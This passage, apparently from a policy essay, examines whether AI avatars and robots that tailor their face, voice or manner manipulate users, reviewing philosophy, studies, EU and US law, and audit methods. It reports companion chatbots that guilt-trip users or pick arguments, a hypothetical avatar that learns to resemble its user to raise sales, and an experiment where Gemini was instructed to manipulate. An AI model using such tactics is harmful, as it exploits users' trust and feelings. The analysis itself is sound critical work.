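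To judge whether a doctor's white coat manipulates patients, it helps to ask whether they would reject its influence if they learned of it. Most patients know why doctors wear white coats and don't mind. They might mind a great deal if a doctor chose an accent and a pair of glasses for each patient, using records of what had made similar patients agree to surgery. Some human sales techniques would fail this test too, but that doesn't excuse machines, since people may tolerate too much from salespeople.

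Influence can fail this test and still seem justified. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. She would certainly reject this influence, but few people would think it wrong on balance. Many philosophers therefore hold that manipulation is wrong unless something more important outweighs or cancels the objection. On that view, a person's likely rejection is a strong but not always decisive reason against a presentation.

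People may also approve of an influence because it worked. Someone who has grown fond of an avatar might forgive whatever the company did to make it likeable. Asking people before they meet the avatar would avoid this, but they might not predict their own reactions well. Users will also disagree, so a company would have to decide whether it needs approval from most users or from every one.

Few philosophers think manipulation is objectionable only when it harms people, because that view would permit any manipulation that benefits its target. For example, someone tricked into joining a sensible pension plan might reasonably resent the trick.

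### What a reward for compliance selects

A system that keeps whichever presentation raises compliance does not measure why people complied. If showing a hurt expression persuades more people than stating an interest rate, the system will show the hurt expression.

Such systems will not necessarily end up manipulating people. Honest reasons may work better, especially with returning customers, and users may abandon a product that feels manipulative. People in Brandt and Wang's experiment were less satisfied with a chatbot that kept adapting its style.

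There is no documented case of an AI agent redesigning its own face, so the closest evidence comes from what chatbots write. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (2026), Hiniker, Chen and colleagues looked for designs that exploit people's desire for relationships to serve the product's interests. They drew on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's exploratory conversations with characters on Character.ai. Some chatbots picked arguments with their users. One user complained that arguing used up the free conversation limit, "and then you have to pay". Other chatbots begged users not to abandon them. One user sometimes deleted such messages and asked for a new reply, but felt bad about ignoring what the chatbot had said.

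These examples concern words, not faces, and the researchers did not test whether rewarding engagement had produced them. They do show that products can develop manipulative behaviour that happens to make money. It is therefore easier to defend a weaker version of the third claim, that rewarding a system for compliance does not discourage manipulation and may encourage it when manipulation works. Hiniker and colleagues propose more than this evidence requires. They would ban optimizing for engagement, and would allow designs that encourage attachment only when these serve a specific goal of the user's.

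It also matters who benefits from the reward. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, compares the problem to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Roxane falls in love with the handsome Christian without knowing that Cyrano wrote his letters. Danaher suggests asking whose motives a deceptive robot's signals serve. The answer may be reassuring when an avatar works for the user, but a retailer's avatar presents a friendly face while serving the retailer's motives.

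### Why a notice may not be enough

Almost everyone in the robot experiments could see that they were dealing with a robot, but knowing this did not remove whatever effect its face or body had on them.

Feelings can also persist despite a person's beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, imagine a machine with an expressive face and voice that is labeled "I am not sentient." A user might believe the label and still feel that the machine has experiences. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, argue similarly from the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute emotions and empathy to a computer program even when one knows what it is. They add that a notice can backfire because some people, particularly those with social anxiety, trust a chatbot more and tell it more when they know it isn't human.

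According to an opinion paper described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026), frequent reminders could also add to the distress of users who are already isolated, though well-timed ones can be useful.

However, Shechtman found that people did much less to build a relationship when they believed they were typing to a program rather than a person. This is compatible with the other findings, because a notice that the user is talking to a machine should weaken influence that depends on mistaking it for a person. The notice has less effect on influence that depends on the machine seeming competent, friendly or in charge, since a machine can seem all of these even when people know what it is.

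A notice about the influence itself would be more relevant, such as "We chose this voice because customers like you buy more when they hear it." People might then discount the voice, though perhaps not completely. Having to give this notice might also embarrass the company into not using the voice.

### Must a machine look like a machine?

The fourth of the British Principles of Robotics is that robots should not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and that their "machine nature should be transparent". A group from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted the principles in 2010, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The fourth principle doesn't require robots to look mechanical. The group thought that robot toys could comfort people who can't keep a pet, and that it was sometimes desirable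 for a robot to seem intelligent.

The drafters worried that a manufacturer could wait until someone was attached to a toy and then claim that it had needs that would cost the owner money. This was a good prediction. Hiniker and colleagues describe chatbots that ask their users to look after them, and note that platforms can profit by selling virtual gifts and clothes for them. The drafters wanted owners to be able to "lift the curtain", a metaphor from *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what a robot really is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. They suggested using a bar code or a public database, but found this principle the hardest of their five to put into words.

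Information about a robot's purpose would help people more than a reminder that it is a robot. But a grieving widow holding a robot seal is unlikely to look up its purpose in a database.

Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger are more concerned with what a human-like design hides. Their paper *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019) builds on earlier work by legal scholars and roboticists, who imagined a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. Leong and Selinger call such designs dishonest anthropomorphism. When people see human features, they automatically expect human abilities and limits. For example, they expect that a robot can't see what its eyes aren't pointed at. A robot can break these expectations without anyone noticing, so Leong and Selinger want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and where they differ from people.

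Danaher accepts the objection to the hidden camera but thinks that critics wrongly group it with simulated feelings. The paper distinguishes three kinds of deception:

- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or feeling that the robot lacks, as when a robot without feelings looks sad.
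- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has, as the averted eyes do.

Danaher argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. People can't look into one another's minds, so they judge whether a friend cares about them by what the friend does. Danaher would apply the same standard to robots, so if a robot consistently does everything people would expect of someone who cares, they are justified in treating its care as genuine. Isolated cues don't meet this standard. Painted eyes, for example, are no evidence that a robot can see.

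Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher discusses, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think expressions of emotion help two parties coordinate their actions, and that people respond to them automatically, without needing a false belief. Leong and Selinger treat the same automatic response as a weakness that companies can exploit.

Danaher's argument is weaker when a system is rewarded for getting people to comply. A friend's worried face is evidence of concern partly because the friend hasn't tried thousands of expressions to see which ones get results. If a system has chosen its worried face that way, the face may be evidence only that the expression is effective. Even if a robot's sad look isn't deceptive, it can still be manipulative, because it's possible to pressure people through guilt without lying to them.

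Danaher is much stricter about concealment. When companies market robots as friends or carers, Danaher thinks the robots, or the companies behind them, owe users the loyalty people expect from friends. A companion that uses its friendly manner to hide surveillance betrays its user, which is worse than the same surveillance by a device that never acted like a friend. An avatar that secretly recorded which of its expressions overcame a user's doubts would presumably betray the user too.

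Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026), reject Danaher's lenient view of appearances. They regard even a human face on a robot as a mild deception, and ask designers to justify each further step:

| Level | What the machine does | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims no human features | Cleaning or delivery robots |
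| 1 | Looks or sounds human-like but says that it is only a machine | Most uses |
| 2 | Implies that it has intentions of its own, without correcting users who believe it | With a strong reason, such as encouraging healthier habits |
| 3 | Claims emotions, desires or a self | Only in rare cases, such as life-or-death situations |

The levels are useful because designers who apply them must explain why a machine needs a human-like feature. But they measure how human a machine claims to be, and its presentation can manipulate people even when it makes little claim to be human. A machine that said "I am only a machine" in an authoritative voice would be at level 1 even if it misled many people.

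### Cuteness as a dark pattern

A dark pattern is a design that exploits people's mental biases to get them to do something they don't want to do, such as a countdown clock that rushes them into a purchase. Lacey and Caudwell apply the term to cute home robots. They argue that a cute robot seems vulnerable and in need of protection, which makes its owners forget how much of their personal data it can access. The robots they had in mind, described in The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*, use cameras, connect to the internet and recognize the faces and voices of family and friends.

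*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) mentions a similar product from the company Curio, stuffed animals that talk through a language model and are intended for children as young as three.

Weerawardhana and colleagues' video study slightly supports Lacey and Caudwell's concern, since more people would show identification to the cute Turtlebot than to the imposing TIAGo. But cuteness can also be innocent. A roboticist quoted by The Next Web (2018) says his team makes educational robots cute so that children will want to play with them. The home robots are objectionable because their harmless look distracts owners from a risk. That risk would be much smaller if the same robots stored nothing and had no internet connection.

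### Matching the look to the task

Designers might instead choose whatever appearance suits the job. Goetz, Kiesler and Powers (2003), in *Matching Robot Appearance and Behavior to Tasks to Improve Human-Robot Cooperation*, compared two ideas about what makes people cooperate with robots. One is that attractive, cheerful robots do best at every task. The other, the matching hypothesis, is that a robot's look and manner should be as serious as its task.

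In an online survey, people chose between drawings of robot heads for various jobs. Among the female-looking heads, they preferred human-like ones for a museum guide or sales representative, and machine-like ones for a security guard or customs inspector. The pattern was weaker for male-looking heads. In a second study, a robot asked people to exercise. They exercised for 53 seconds when the robot was serious and 25 seconds when it was playful. In a third study, the playful robot did better when the task was inventing recipes with jellybeans.

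These results support the matching hypothesis, but only the survey varied how the robots looked. The compliance studies changed what the robot said, so they don't show that a serious face would make people exercise longer.

The hypothesis also covers only whether an appearance is effective, not whether using it is right. A serious look can help people recognize that a request is important, but it can equally make a trivial or harmful request seem important. A system that learned to match its look to each task would be good at both helping and misleading people in this way.

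### Matching the look to moral status

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose an emotional alignment design policy, under which artificial beings should provoke emotions that fit their real capacities and moral status, whatever the task. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) suggested an earlier version of the policy in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*.

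A design can provoke too much emotion, too little, or the wrong kind. If a simple tool has an adorable face, its owner may spend money on it that their children need for the dentist. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with a mind like an adult human's in a bland box, which can plead for its life only by displaying "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". People might delete it without much thought, even if someone had told them what it was. A miserable assistant that always looks delighted to work can provoke the wrong kind of emotion.

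The most serious objection to the policy is that nobody knows how to establish a machine's moral status. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the policy assumes we can judge this with reasonable confidence, and recommends that designers meanwhile avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Sebo reply that a design can express uncertainty. The more likely a system is to matter morally, the more features such as faces and voices it could have.

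Another objection is that adults should be free to love an object if they want to. Schwitzgebel and Sebo have some sympathy with this. They suggest that governments might allow clearly labelled products for adults but not for children. They also see nothing wrong with strong feelings in fiction or role-play, as long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy might even call for a system to adapt its presentation to each user. People react differently to the same face, so a system could tone down its expressions for users who become too attached. They acknowledge that people might find this invasive, since the system would have to assess each user's feelings. A company could also use that assessment to find the users who are easiest to exploit.

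### A cute robot that gets patients to take their medicine

A small robot with big eyes can remind patients to take their pills. The Next Web reports that Catalia Health left robotic weight-loss coaches in patients' homes for two months. When the company came to collect the robots, the patients had named them and dressed them in hats and scarves, and did not want to give them back.

A cute robot seems acceptable for a patient who wants to take their medicine but forgets. The robot serves the patient's own goal, and the patient would probably not mind learning that the designers had made it cute on purpose. Babel and colleagues also allow some implied personality in health coaches, though they recognize that others may disagree.

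The case changes if the patient has decided to stop taking the drug because of its side effects. A robot that droops sadly when the patient refuses would then put the same kind of pressure on them as the doctor who gets upset. It would also make it harder for the patient to refuse treatment, a right that Boden and colleagues say designers of care robots must respect. A better robot would look the same whatever the patient decided, ask about the side effects and offer to tell the doctor. If the robot also reported missed doses to an insurer, its harmless appearance would raise the concern that Lacey and Caudwell describe.

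Manipulation is harder to judge when a patient has dementia, because the patient may be unable to understand the influence and so unable to accept or reject it. An opinion piece in Technology and Society suggests that deception might be justified in caring for people with dementia, but leaves open whether robots should be able to deceive. Relatives could consider what the patient would have wanted earlier in life, although few people will have expressed a view about robots.

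Cuteness might not even get people to take their pills. People exercised longer for Goetz and colleagues' serious robot than for their playful one, and taking pills is more like exercising than like tasting jellybeans, the task in which the playful robot did better.

### A commanding robot in a fire

An evacuation robot with bright lights, a uniform and a loud, firm voice is designed to make people obey before they have time to think. People in a burning building want to get out, so few would object afterwards to having been hurried, even though the design seems to bypass their judgement. The robot's commanding appearance also gives them an accurate impression, provided that it can guide them out.

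The volunteers in the Georgia Tech experiment followed a robot they had just watched get lost. If a robot looks equally authoritative whether or not its navigation works, its appearance gives people false confidence when a mistake could kill them. A responsible designer would therefore make the robot's presentation depend on its reliability. When it lost its way, it would turn off its lights and tell people to follow the exit signs.

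Even in this life-or-death situation, the robot doesn't need the most extreme level of human-like deception. It can give clear directions without claiming to be frightened or to care about anyone. Calming someone who is panicking might be an exception, and Technology and Society mentions this as another possible use for deception.

The justification also ends when the emergency ends. If the owner of a shopping centre used the same uniform and voice the next day to direct people to a sale, those people would have good reason to object.

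### An avatar that comes to resemble its user

Suppose a shopping assistant's face changes a little each day until it has many of the user's own features. The system learned to do this because it slightly increased sales, though nobody at the company asked for it.

This is the clearest case of manipulation among the three. The resemblance is no evidence of the products' quality, the change is too slow to notice, and most users would probably be disturbed to learn of it. If Klenk is right that disregard for people's reasons is enough for manipulation, no one needs to have intended it. A rule requiring machines to identify themselves as machines would not prevent it, because the user has always known that the assistant is an avatar.

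There is only weak evidence that making an AI system's face resemble the user's would influence the user. Giang and colleagues found that people did not invest more with partners whose faces resembled their own. If the resemblance had no effect, the first claim in the argument for constraints would not hold in this case. There would still be something wrong with the attempt, just as a failed lie is still a lie, and the company would have used images of the user's face for a purpose the user never agreed to.

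Consent could make the same face acceptable. Some people might like an exercise coach that looks like them, and in the study of personalized nudging described earlier, participants knew that the avatars were modelled on themselves. The company could ask the shopping assistant's users whether they want this. If it expects most of them to refuse, it already has reason to think that using the face without asking would be unacceptable.

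## Constraints in law, standards and developers' rules

Most rules on AI concern what a system says or does, and very few mention its face or voice. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, which are chatbots designed for personal and emotionally engaging conversation. Several general laws might still apply to them. General laws might also cover a shopping assistant that learns which face gets the most people to say yes, depending on how each law defines manipulation, whom it protects and how much harm someone has to prove.

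### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. The law firm Wiggin quotes it as banning AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if these techniques distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The wording doesn't mention appearance, but it doesn't limit manipulation to words either.

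The ban can cover a system that found an effective face by trial and error, despite the word "purposefully" in the rule. A technique can break the rule through its effect as well as its objective, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. Klenk's definition of manipulation doesn't require an intention to manipulate either.

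The requirement of significant harm excludes most everyday cases. If a shopping assistant gradually takes on its user's features and sells an extra pair of shoes, the harm is probably too small. A bank's avatar that uses a hurt look to persuade a pensioner to make a ruinous investment would be much more likely to meet the requirement. The case is less clear when a system costs each of a million users a few euros. The Act counts harm to groups as well as to individuals, but a court would have to decide whether many small losses add up to significant harm.

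A technique must also have led people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is hard to prove for any one person. In the earlier hypothetical example, matching users with faces raised agreement from 50% to 56%. The company's records could show this increase, but not which users agreed because of the matching.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. According to Wiggin, they give examples of systems that would break it, but they aren't binding. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the consumer organization BEUC, calls the Act's protections against manipulation and dependency "feeble safeguards".

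### Telling people that they face a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design certain AI systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission justifies the rule on the grounds that AI is becoming harder to tell from people and poses risks of impersonation, fraud and "manipulation at scale". It published *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

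This duty would not stop an assistant from changing its face to win people over. The assistant could announce in the first minute that it was an AI and then try a different voice every day.

Another part of Article 50 could be more useful because it requires organizations to tell people when they use systems that recognize emotions or sort people into categories from biometric data, as CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* explains. An avatar would probably need such a notice if it watched a customer's face for signs of doubt and softened its expression in response, or if it guessed a customer's age from a camera image and chose a matching face. A system that learned the same things from clicks and past purchases would not need one, because those are not biometric data. JD.com's system for tailoring advertising images, for example, relied on shopping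 records.

Even where the duty applies, the notice concerns what the system detects about the user and doesn't have to mention that the system uses this information to choose its own face.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would cover many cases that Article 5 misses. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which already bans misleading and aggressive selling. The Commission argues in the explanatory memorandum that the directive was written for a market that existed before personalization and the attention economy.

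Article 10(1) of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid traders to design or run a website or app in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Nobody would have to prove significant harm. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar one in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. Of the EU's existing and proposed rules, this one would most clearly cover an avatar that changed its face to make a sale.

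Other parts of the proposal would strengthen the ban. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". A voice that kept people talking against their interests might therefore break the rules even if it sold them nothing. The proposal also covers vulnerability caused by personal circumstances, not just by age or disability. This could protect a recently bereaved person from an avatar that exploited their grief.

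The proposal would also ban ten dark patterns outright. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that one is presenting the refusal of an offer as the wrong choice. A leaked draft described in Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* also listed constant pressure to change a choice consumers have already made. The bank's avatar that looks hurt when a customer hesitates arguably does the first through its expression alone, and if it keeps looking hurt after the customer has said no, it may also do the second. The Commission could later add patterns to the list without a new law, so it could ban a specific trick, such as secretly copying the user's face, once there was evidence that companies used it.

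However, the proposal covers only traders dealing with consumers, so it would not apply to a police robot, an employer's AI manager or an avatar that campaigns for a political party. A physical robot in a shop may also not count as an online interface, although the general ban on unfair selling would still apply to it.

Tailoring a presentation to adults would also remain legal unless it was manipulative or otherwise unfair. Article 12 would restrict advertising based on personal profiles only if the trader was reasonably certain that the consumer was a minor, or if the profile used sensitive data about matters such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include one.

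Articles 26 and 27 cover AI agents that buy things for people. Users would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. Dolejš reports that, according to a legal scholar whose work the Commission relied on, the accompanying duty to inform users should stop agents from becoming "double agents". These rules limit what an agent may do for its user but don't restrict how it looks or sounds, so a reassuring voice could still persuade people to let the agent buy without asking.

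As of December 2026 this is only a proposal, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position. If it passes, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements.

### Rules on companions and children

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act, to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that under the KIDS Act chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv,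 *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

The main provision, Article 14, would require companies to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would apply to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. It could cover an affectionate voice or a face that looks sad when a child logs off. But it probably would not cover a stern voice that got a child to obey without pretending to be a friend, so it addresses attachment better than obedience.

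The article's rule on memory would restrict adaptive presentation more directly, because by default chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except for safety reasons. A system that followed this rule could not remember from one conversation to the next which face had worked on a particular child. It could still adapt during a single conversation, or use a face that had worked on other children. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

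Enforcing the main provision would be difficult because dependency develops gradually, through conversations that might each seem harmless, and because a design that has little effect on a 17-year-old might strongly affect a 10-year-old. Companies would have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards. The smallest firms would be exempt from the monitoring, so a popular companion app from a tiny company could avoid the duty most likely to reveal a problem.

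Other governments have also concentrated on companions. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'* reports that critics have called the proposed ban "Orwellian". In the United States, California's SB 243 and New York's companion law require operators to tell users that a companion is not human. More unusually, SB 243 also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

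Neither of these notices would have to mention a change of face or voice. SB 243 might not cover the shopping assistant at all, because the law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) criticizes this kind of distinction, finding that separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company isn't meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design. The same reasoning applies to presentation, since a face can win people's trust in a shop as well as in a companion app.

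The Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would bar companies from giving minors chatbots with features known to increase addiction, compulsive use or unhealthy attachment. The bill is unusual in naming a visual feature. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), it lists avatars as potentially addictive, along with typing bubbles, stored personal information and impersonation of a real person. Companies could face penalties of up to $5,000 for each minor affected.

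Mentioning avatars explicitly makes the rule easier to enforce, but the term may be both too broad and too narrow. It covers a cartoon owl that helps with fractions but not an affectionate voice without a picture. The experiments on appearance also give little reason to think that having an avatar matters more than how it behaves.

### Voluntary principles and company rules

Voluntary rules can cover details that laws leave out. Under the voluntary British Principles of Robotics, robots should not be designed deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, but this would be hard to apply to a voice that became slightly firmer when selling insurance to a healthy, well-informed adult.

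OpenAI's preset voices for ChatGPT are close to a fixed set of approved presentations, but they fix only the basic voice. The model can still vary its tone and pace within each one, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a change of manner can be enough to influence people. OpenAI could fairly easily extend its tests for emotional reliance to cover different tones of voice. It could also drop these tests, because no regulator required them.

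### Comparing possible constraints

Regulators and companies could restrict a system's choice of presentation in several ways, and could combine them.

| Constraint | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of approved presentations | Untested designs, including copies of the user's face | Variety and some helpful tailoring | Matching each user with the most persuasive design in the set |
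| No optimization for compliance or engagement | Learning which look gets people to agree or stay | Slower improvement of coaches and tutors | Optimization for a substitute, such as sales |
| User control, with a plain default | Changes that users did not ask for | More settings, and a duller product for people who ignore them | Influence from the design a user picks |
| Notice of any change | Slow or hidden changes | Interruptions | Influence from the first design and from small shifts in tone |
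| Stricter limits for children, medicine and police | Pressure on people who cannot easily refuse | Age checks, and fewer designs that help pupils or patients | Influence on everyone else |
| Disclosure that the system is an AI | Mistaking a machine for a person | Very little | Influence on people who know it is a machine |

A fixed set of faces and voices would make a company's designs much easier to check, because someone could test every one before release. But it would not prevent tailoring, which worked with only two faces in the hypothetical example. To prevent that, a rule would also have to restrict how the system assigns faces to people, for example by giving everyone the same default.

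Forbidding developers to optimize AI systems for compliance would address the cause more directly, since a system that is never rewarded when people comply is less likely to adopt a persuasive face. Hiniker and colleagues propose a similar ban on optimizing for engagement. But companies have many measures of success, and most of them depend partly on people saying yes. A shop that rewarded its assistant for sales could truthfully say that it did not reward compliance. Designers could also test different faces themselves and give the system the most persuasive one.

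A complete ban might go too far. For example, somebody who wants to run three times a week may want an AI exercise coach that learns how to get them to do it. A better rule might allow optimization for a goal the user has chosen, if the company measures results over months and counts people who quit as failures. This rule would be harder to enforce than a complete ban, because a company could describe almost any goal as the user's own.

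User control would suit people who know what they want, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the Digital Fairness Act already leaves too much of the work to users. For example, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users could switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling under the proposal, so those who did nothing would presumably keep them. With a plain default, the assistant would instead start with a neutral voice and no face, and users who wanted more could ask for it.

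Even then, choice might not reduce influence. In Brandt and Wang's experiment, people who had created their own avatar felt more rapport with the chatbot, so a user who picked a favourite face might become easier to persuade. Letting users choose would still make the influence more acceptable, because they would have invited it.

Notifying users of changes would work best when the changes are large and infrequent. An assistant could easily tell its user that the company has given it a new face because that face increases sales. But a speech model changes its tone many times a minute, and announcing every change would make a conversation impossible to follow. Regulators would need to set a threshold for notice, but a company could stay below it by making many small changes, as happens with the avatar that slowly comes to resemble its user. Comparing each new version with the first one the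 user encountered would close this gap.

The case for stricter limits is strongest where people cannot freely leave. A patient depends on treatment, and someone stopped by a police robot may break the law by leaving. The evidence doesn't show that an imposing body makes people obey a robot more, but police are the least likely to need a robot that charms or intimidates people into giving up a right. A sensible limit would be a plain, consistent design that identifies the robot's role and changes only for safety, such as a louder voice in an emergency. For children, the main practical problem is identifying who is a child. The Digital Fairness Act would not require traders to collect extra data to determine age, which protects privacy but weakens the rule.

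Disclosing that a system is an AI takes so little effort that it could be required almost everywhere, but it solves the smallest part of the problem. It would do more to make a plain design the default and ban developers from assigning each user a face based on how likely it is to make them comply. This would stop systems from finding each person's weakness while leaving users free to choose a livelier design.

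### Do AI systems need special rules?

*The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the European Commission that EU law already addresses the harms the new act is meant to prevent. Their argument has some merit, although they have an obvious interest in avoiding regulation. A false badge is misleading whether a person or an avatar wears it, and aggressive selling is still unacceptable when software does it.

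General law has already cost AI companion companies money. Mills reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million fine under the EU's data protection law against the companion app Replika, whose age checks were found inadequate. Settlements don't establish that a company broke the law, and a face or voice doesn't seem to have been the central issue in any of these cases.

Special rules could also remove designs that help people. In one experiment, students learned more when a robot tutor was physically present, and a robot that people like may keep them company or encourage them to exercise. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns against cutting children off from beneficial tools and recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills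 in US states, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. A law about faces would be premature by the standard of documented harm, because a human-like appearance has a small average effect on trust and there is no documented case of an AI agent redesigning its own face.

General law is hard to enforce when nobody notices the violation. A customer can complain about a false badge, but few would notice that an assistant's voice had become firmer, and none could know that other customers heard a different one. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that existing EU law contains many of the right principles for AI companions, but that they will be difficult to enforce because much of the harm happens in private conversations and affects users unevenly. It recommends a duty of care for AI systems in emotionally sensitive settings, and argues that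 enforcement will be nearly impossible unless somebody systematically monitors manipulative designs.

A general ban like Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act is probably broad enough to cover selling to consumers, and a separate offence of manipulation by face or voice would add little. It would be more useful to require companies that tailor an AI's presentation to record which versions they showed, to whom, and what the system was rewarded for. This would cost honest companies little, since they need most of these records to run the system, and it wouldn't restrict helpful designs. Police, employers and political campaigns would still need separate rules, because consumer law doesn't cover how they use an AI's appearance.

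## How an auditor could measure the influence of presentation

If a regulator suspects that a bank's avatar uses its face or voice to push customers into bad decisions, an auditor could inspect the avatar's design, run an experiment on people, or examine the system's objective and logs. Inspection costs the least because it needs only a phone, but it can't measure influence. An experiment can measure it, but only for the presentations the auditor chooses to test. Logs are the best way to find out whether different customers see different faces, but the bank has to hand them over.

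### Inspecting the design

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, inspected five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script through sign-up, free use and paid use, and told each app's character that they were going to cancel and delete the app. Pairs of researchers then reviewed the recordings and noted every dark pattern. They also noted "anthropomorphism", by which they meant designs that present the character as human, not what users believe about it.

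The AI Accountability Lab's policy brief on the results, *AI Companions* (2026), reports 276 dark patterns and 171 instances of anthropomorphism. Of the dark patterns, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information, 100 involved how the apps presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X", and 89 fitted neither category. Of the instances of anthropomorphism, 67 were in the interface and 84 were in the AI model's output. The researchers couldn't tell which of the two the other 20 came from.

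Few of these findings concern a face or voice. The researchers used a checklist to record whether an app presented its character as having feelings, a personal history, empathy or the ability to act in the physical world, with one open question for anything else. They did notice that Replika puts the character's avatar in the background of its subscription screens, and that Paradot charges more for white skin tones than for others. An auditor would need more specific questions, such as whether the face changes when a user refuses an offer and whether users can switch it off.

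Existing lists of dark patterns have the same gap. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. The patterns come from earlier research, and the report does not count how often products use them. Only one, the "cuteness of companions", is mainly about looks, and none is mainly about voice. Two others, tailoring emotional appeals to each user and targeting users when they are vulnerable, would cover adaptive presentation. According to the report, there is no evidence yet that chatbot companies target users when they are vulnerable.

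Inspecting only the most popular apps could also miss the worst ones. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) found 489 companion apps and inspected 30: the 10 with the most reviews, another 10 chosen at random from the top tenth, and 10 chosen at random from the rest. They sent the same nine messages in each app and found that photorealistic companions were widespread.

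### What a count of features cannot show

The number of instances of anthropomorphism in an app doesn't measure how much they influence people. Rauh and colleagues recorded 58 in Paradot and 18 in Linky, but a single hurt look when someone tries to cancel might influence them more than twenty mentions of a character's hobbies. The count also depends on how many screens the inspector opens and who counts. The researchers disagreed about only 5 of the 171 instances, but each pair had compared notes and merged their lists, so another team might get a different total.

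The policy brief acknowledges that it is hard to confirm how well these designs manipulate users, but argues that using known manipulative designs is enough to show the designer's intent. That inference is reasonable for a subscription button but weaker for the 84 instances that an AI model generated. Joshi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's dark patterns can emerge from the model's behaviour without anyone intending them.

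The best evidence against relying on counts comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either discussed a decision about public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read cards about it. Some versions of the model were instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Others had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

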